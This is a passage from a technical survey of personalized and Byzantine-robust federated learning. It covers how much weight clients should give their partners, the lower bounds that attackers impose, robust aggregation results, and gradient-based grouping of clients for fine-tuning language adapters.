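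The same partner becomes less useful as the client gets more data, because d² is measured relative to the client's own random error. Suppose the optima differ by half the standard deviation of a single example. With 4 examples each, d² is 1 and the best weight is 0.33. With 100 examples each, d² is 25 and the best weight is 0.04. Equal weighting then gives 6.75 times the error of training alone.

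Averaging several partners helps because their random errors largely cancel, and so do some of their differences from the client. Suppose eight partners' optima are scattered at random around the same centre as the client's own, each at an average squared difference of 8 from the client's. The average of the eight optima is at a squared difference of 4.5, so the best total weight on the partners rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and the error falls from 0.90 to 0.82.

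By contrast, *SP-CACW* (2026) derives weights that are exactly zero for clients whose bias exceeds a threshold. The results differ because *SP-CACW* minimises an upper bound in which the bias term grows with w instead of w². In the two-client example, this bound gives a best weight of (2 − d²)/4, which reaches zero at d² = 2, where the exact calculation still gives 0.25. Keeping a more distant partner reduces the error less (by a tenth at d² = 8), so dropping it may well be sensible when the client has only a rough idea of d².

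### Estimating the difference

The three trust signals are all attempts to estimate d², and each one also picks up something else.

Weight similarity compares the two trained models, including their random errors. In the example, the expected squared distance between the two estimates is d² + 2, so it is 2 even when the clients have identical needs. A client could estimate this noise by training separately on two halves of its data and comparing the results.

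Validation performance comes closer to what the client needs, because the partner's expected squared error on the client's task is 1 + d². If the client knew both models' errors, it could find the best weight by weighting each model by the inverse of its error, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do with predictions. But a language model's loss also includes the unpredictability of the text itself, and the client usually doesn't know how large that is. Suppose the client's model has a loss of 3.6 and the partner's has 3.7. If the best possible loss is 3.5, the errors are 0.1 and 0.2, and the partner should get a weight of 0.33. If the best possible loss is 3.0, the errors are 0.6 and 0.7, and the partner should get 0.46.

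Prediction agreement measures the distance between the models' outputs, so it also includes both models' random errors.

### Unusual clients and attackers

So far, the partner has been honest. Now suppose that nine clients send a server the value 0 and a tenth sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth client is honest but has unusual data, and 0 if it is an attacker. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any answer it gives will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

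Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a lower bound. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least an amount on the order of

δζ²/μ,

where δ is the share of attackers, ζ² is the average squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves. More rounds of training don't remove this error. The bound disappears only if there are no attackers or if the honest clients' gradients are all the same.

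Some aggregation rules do much worse than the bound requires. If half the clients hold the value 1 and half hold −1, the average is 0, but Krum and the median return 1 or −1 even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues also designed a "mimic" attack, in which all attackers copy one honest client. No filter can tell the copies from the original, and the copied client gets too much influence. The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits when different clients hold different digits. The test without attackers used 20 clients and made some digits much rarer than others. The mimic tests used 25 clients, including 5 attackers.

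| Rule | No attackers, some digits rare | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.75 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a starting guess and then averages all of them, so it doesn't discard updates from clients with unusual data. Bucketing averages the updates in small random groups (pairs, in this test) before applying the aggregation rule. This makes the inputs more alike, but with pairs it can double the share of inputs that contain an attacker's update. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) says that bucketing has no worst-case guarantee, because in some rounds the random groups may not reduce the differences, and attackers can do the most damage in those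 rounds.

The lower bound can be avoided if a single model can be optimal for every honest client at once. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero as training approaches that model, and an attacker's gradient stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training reaches the true optimum in this case if the attackers' share and the remaining differences between clients are small enough. They argue that a single large neural network can usually be optimal for every honest client.

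### When attackers are the majority

Suppose 40 clients send values near 0 and 60 send values near 10. The right answer is 10 if the larger group is honest and 0 if the smaller group is. A rule that uses only these values gives the same answer in both cases. If it follows the larger group, attackers can control it as soon as they outnumber the honest clients. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that when honest clients differ from one another, any guarantee fails at a share of attackers below the usual one half.

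He and colleagues note that CLAIR's majority condition covers the worst case, in which all contaminated clients behave identically. A smaller share of compatible clients may be enough if the contaminated ones differ from one another.

Outside information can settle which clients to trust. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) proposes that the learner produce a short list of possible answers, then use a small set of verified data to choose among them. If 30% of the clients are honest, at most three separate groups can be that large, so a list of three may be enough. FLTrust's clean server data and a client's own held-out text serve the same purpose as the verified data.

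According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the number of trusted examples can be much smaller than the number of dimensions. A client with a 590,000-parameter adapter may therefore need only a modest amount of text to choose among three candidates. However, earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, and the best item on an inaccurate list can still be a poor model.

### How much to collaborate when some clients attack

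A client that builds its own model can limit the damage by relying partly on itself. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how much it should do so. Each client minimises

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × the honest clients' average loss,

where the collaboration level λ runs from 0 (training alone) to 1 (full collaboration). Since the client doesn't know who is honest, it estimates the second part with a robust aggregation rule. The rule's quality is a number κ: its squared error is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest inputs.

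For estimating a mean, Allouah and colleagues derive an upper bound on the client's error. Leaving out a factor close to 1, the bound is lowest at

λ = v / ((1 + κ)v + b² + κΔ²).

Here v is the variance of the client's own estimate, b² is the squared distance between its true mean and the honest average, and Δ² is the average of b² over all honest clients. The effect of attackers is captured by κ, which grows with their share. The next table uses n = 20 clients, f of them attackers, with v = 1 and κ = f/(n − 2f), the value Allouah and colleagues use in their simulations.

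| | No attackers | 4 attackers | 9 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Best λ, identical honest clients | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Best λ, with b² = Δ² = 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With nine attackers, a client should rely mostly on its own data even if all the honest clients are identical. But in a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of them attackers, collaborating at the right level halved the error compared with training alone.

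For classification into two classes, the corresponding formula is

λ ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ) / ((f/n)G²),

cut off at 0 and 1. P measures the complexity of the model class, m is the number of local examples, Φ is the discrepancy between the client's data distribution and the honest average, and G² limits how much honest gradients differ. If Φ is larger than √(P/m), the client should train alone even if nobody attacks. As with *SP-CACW*, the exact zero comes from a bound in which the bias grows in proportion to the weight. The formula also ignores constants, so it shows which way λ should move but is no use for setting an exact value.

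The classification result assumes that fewer than half the clients are attackers and that the losses are smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards in every direction, with a single optimum). The experiments went somewhat beyond these assumptions by including a small neural network for handwritten digits. When nine of the 20 clients were attackers, full collaboration failed, with accuracy below 50%. With three or six attackers and little local data, a collaboration level between 0 and 1 gave the best results on the digits. When clients had plenty of data, they did better with less collaboration.

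Allouah and colleagues identified the best λ after seeing the results. A real client would have to choose it with held-out data, which introduces the noise described earlier. The method also requires every client to compute a gradient at every other client's model in each step. λ only sets how much a client trusts itself relative to the group as a whole, so a French client can't use it to favour other French clients over German ones.

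### Groups based on gradients

Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, let each client look for its own group. In every round, client i does the following:

1. It sends its current model to all other clients, and each of them returns the gradient of its own loss at that model.
2. It takes its own gradient as the first estimate of its group's centre.
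3. It keeps every gradient within a radius τ of the centre, replaces each of the others with the centre itself, and averages the results to get a new centre.
4. It repeats the third step several times and then uses the final centre to update its model.

A very large malicious gradient has no effect because the client replaces it, so an attacker does the most damage by sending one just inside the radius.

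Comparing clients' gradients can reveal differences that comparing their losses misses. Suppose two clients have the losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², and must choose between a model at x = −1.5 and one at x = 0. Both have a lower loss at 0, so a method that groups clients by loss puts them together. But their gradients at 0 are +1 and −1, which shows that they should be in separate groups, because the gradients average to zero and the shared model never moves.

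If all clients in a group have data from the same distribution, the squared error of the estimated centre is at most on the order of

σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + β_iσΔ,

where σ is the noise in a single gradient, n_i is the size of client i's group, Δ is now the distance between groups, and β_i is the share of malicious clients. The first term is the error the client would have if it knew its group. The second is the cost of having to find the group, and the third is the damage from attackers. Widely separated groups are easier to find, but they also call for a larger radius, which leaves attackers more room.

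Ignoring constants, with σ = 1, Δ = 20 and a group of 20 clients, the bound is 0.10 without attackers and 1.10 with 5% attackers. The client's own gradient has an error of 1, so the bound doesn't show that collaboration is worthwhile with 5% attackers, although the actual damage may be much smaller than the bound.

The result requires the malicious share of clients to be at most a constant times the share in client i's own group. For a client with rare data, this is much stricter than requiring an honest majority. If only three of 100 clients have Catalan text, a handful of attackers could void their guarantee, while a large group of Spanish clients would keep theirs.

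The proof for full training allows non-convex losses and different data among clients in the same group. It requires that a model that is optimal for the group also be optimal for each member, and that gradients differ clearly between groups.

Werner and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with four groups of 75 clients. Each group either saw the images at a different rotation or used different labels for the same digits. These are the accuracies in percent:

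| | Different rotations | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| FedAvg | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| IFCA, groups by loss | 54.6 | 65.4 |
| Groups by gradient | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Known groups | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Of the methods that were not given the groups in advance, only grouping by gradient beat training alone, but it achieved less than a third of the gain possible with known groups. This may be partly because the researchers split the 300 clients into 16 random subgroups in each round to save computation, which left each client with only four or five suitable partners at a time.

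In another test, 200 attackers joined 200 honest clients and sent either very large or reversed gradients. The method still reached high accuracy, while FedAvg's model deteriorated badly. These attacks were crude, and gradients just inside the radius would have been a harder test.

### From simple losses to fine-tuned language models

The argument that a server can't always tell an unusual client from an attacker also applies to language models, because it only requires that both send the same messages. The formulas for the best weight carry over less well because they depend on distances between optima, and two clients' LoRA factors can be far apart even when their models are the same. The losses also aren't convex.

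Small adapters may also be unable to get around the lower bound. In Wagner and colleagues' experiments, a rank-4 adapter was too small to learn even one language well, so a single one seems unlikely to be optimal for French, Italian and German at once.

*Lorica* (2025) provides some indirect evidence from LoRA. It studied federated adversarial fine-tuning, which trains models to resist inputs designed to fool them. In its plot of the clients' adapters, the Byzantine client's adapter overlapped with those of some honest clients with unusual data. Discarding every adapter that has drifted can speed up training, but it also discards what some honest clients learned, which is the problem behind the lower bound.

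Tao and colleagues, by contrast, separated malicious updates from benign ones with a classifier trained on labelled examples of an attack. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because those examples are outside information. But the classifier depends on clients starting LoRA from the same random seed as its training examples, transfers poorly to other base models, and may become less reliable as the global model changes over many rounds.

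CLAIR's theory comes closest to describing the trade-off between collaborating and training alone. In this theory, CLAIR's refined models beat local fine-tuning when averaging removes more error than imperfect alignment between clients adds.

A more direct test would fine-tune one language model many times, independently varying the share of attackers and how much honest clients differ from each other. If the lower bound is a good guide, the damage remaining under the best defences should grow roughly with the product of these two quantities.
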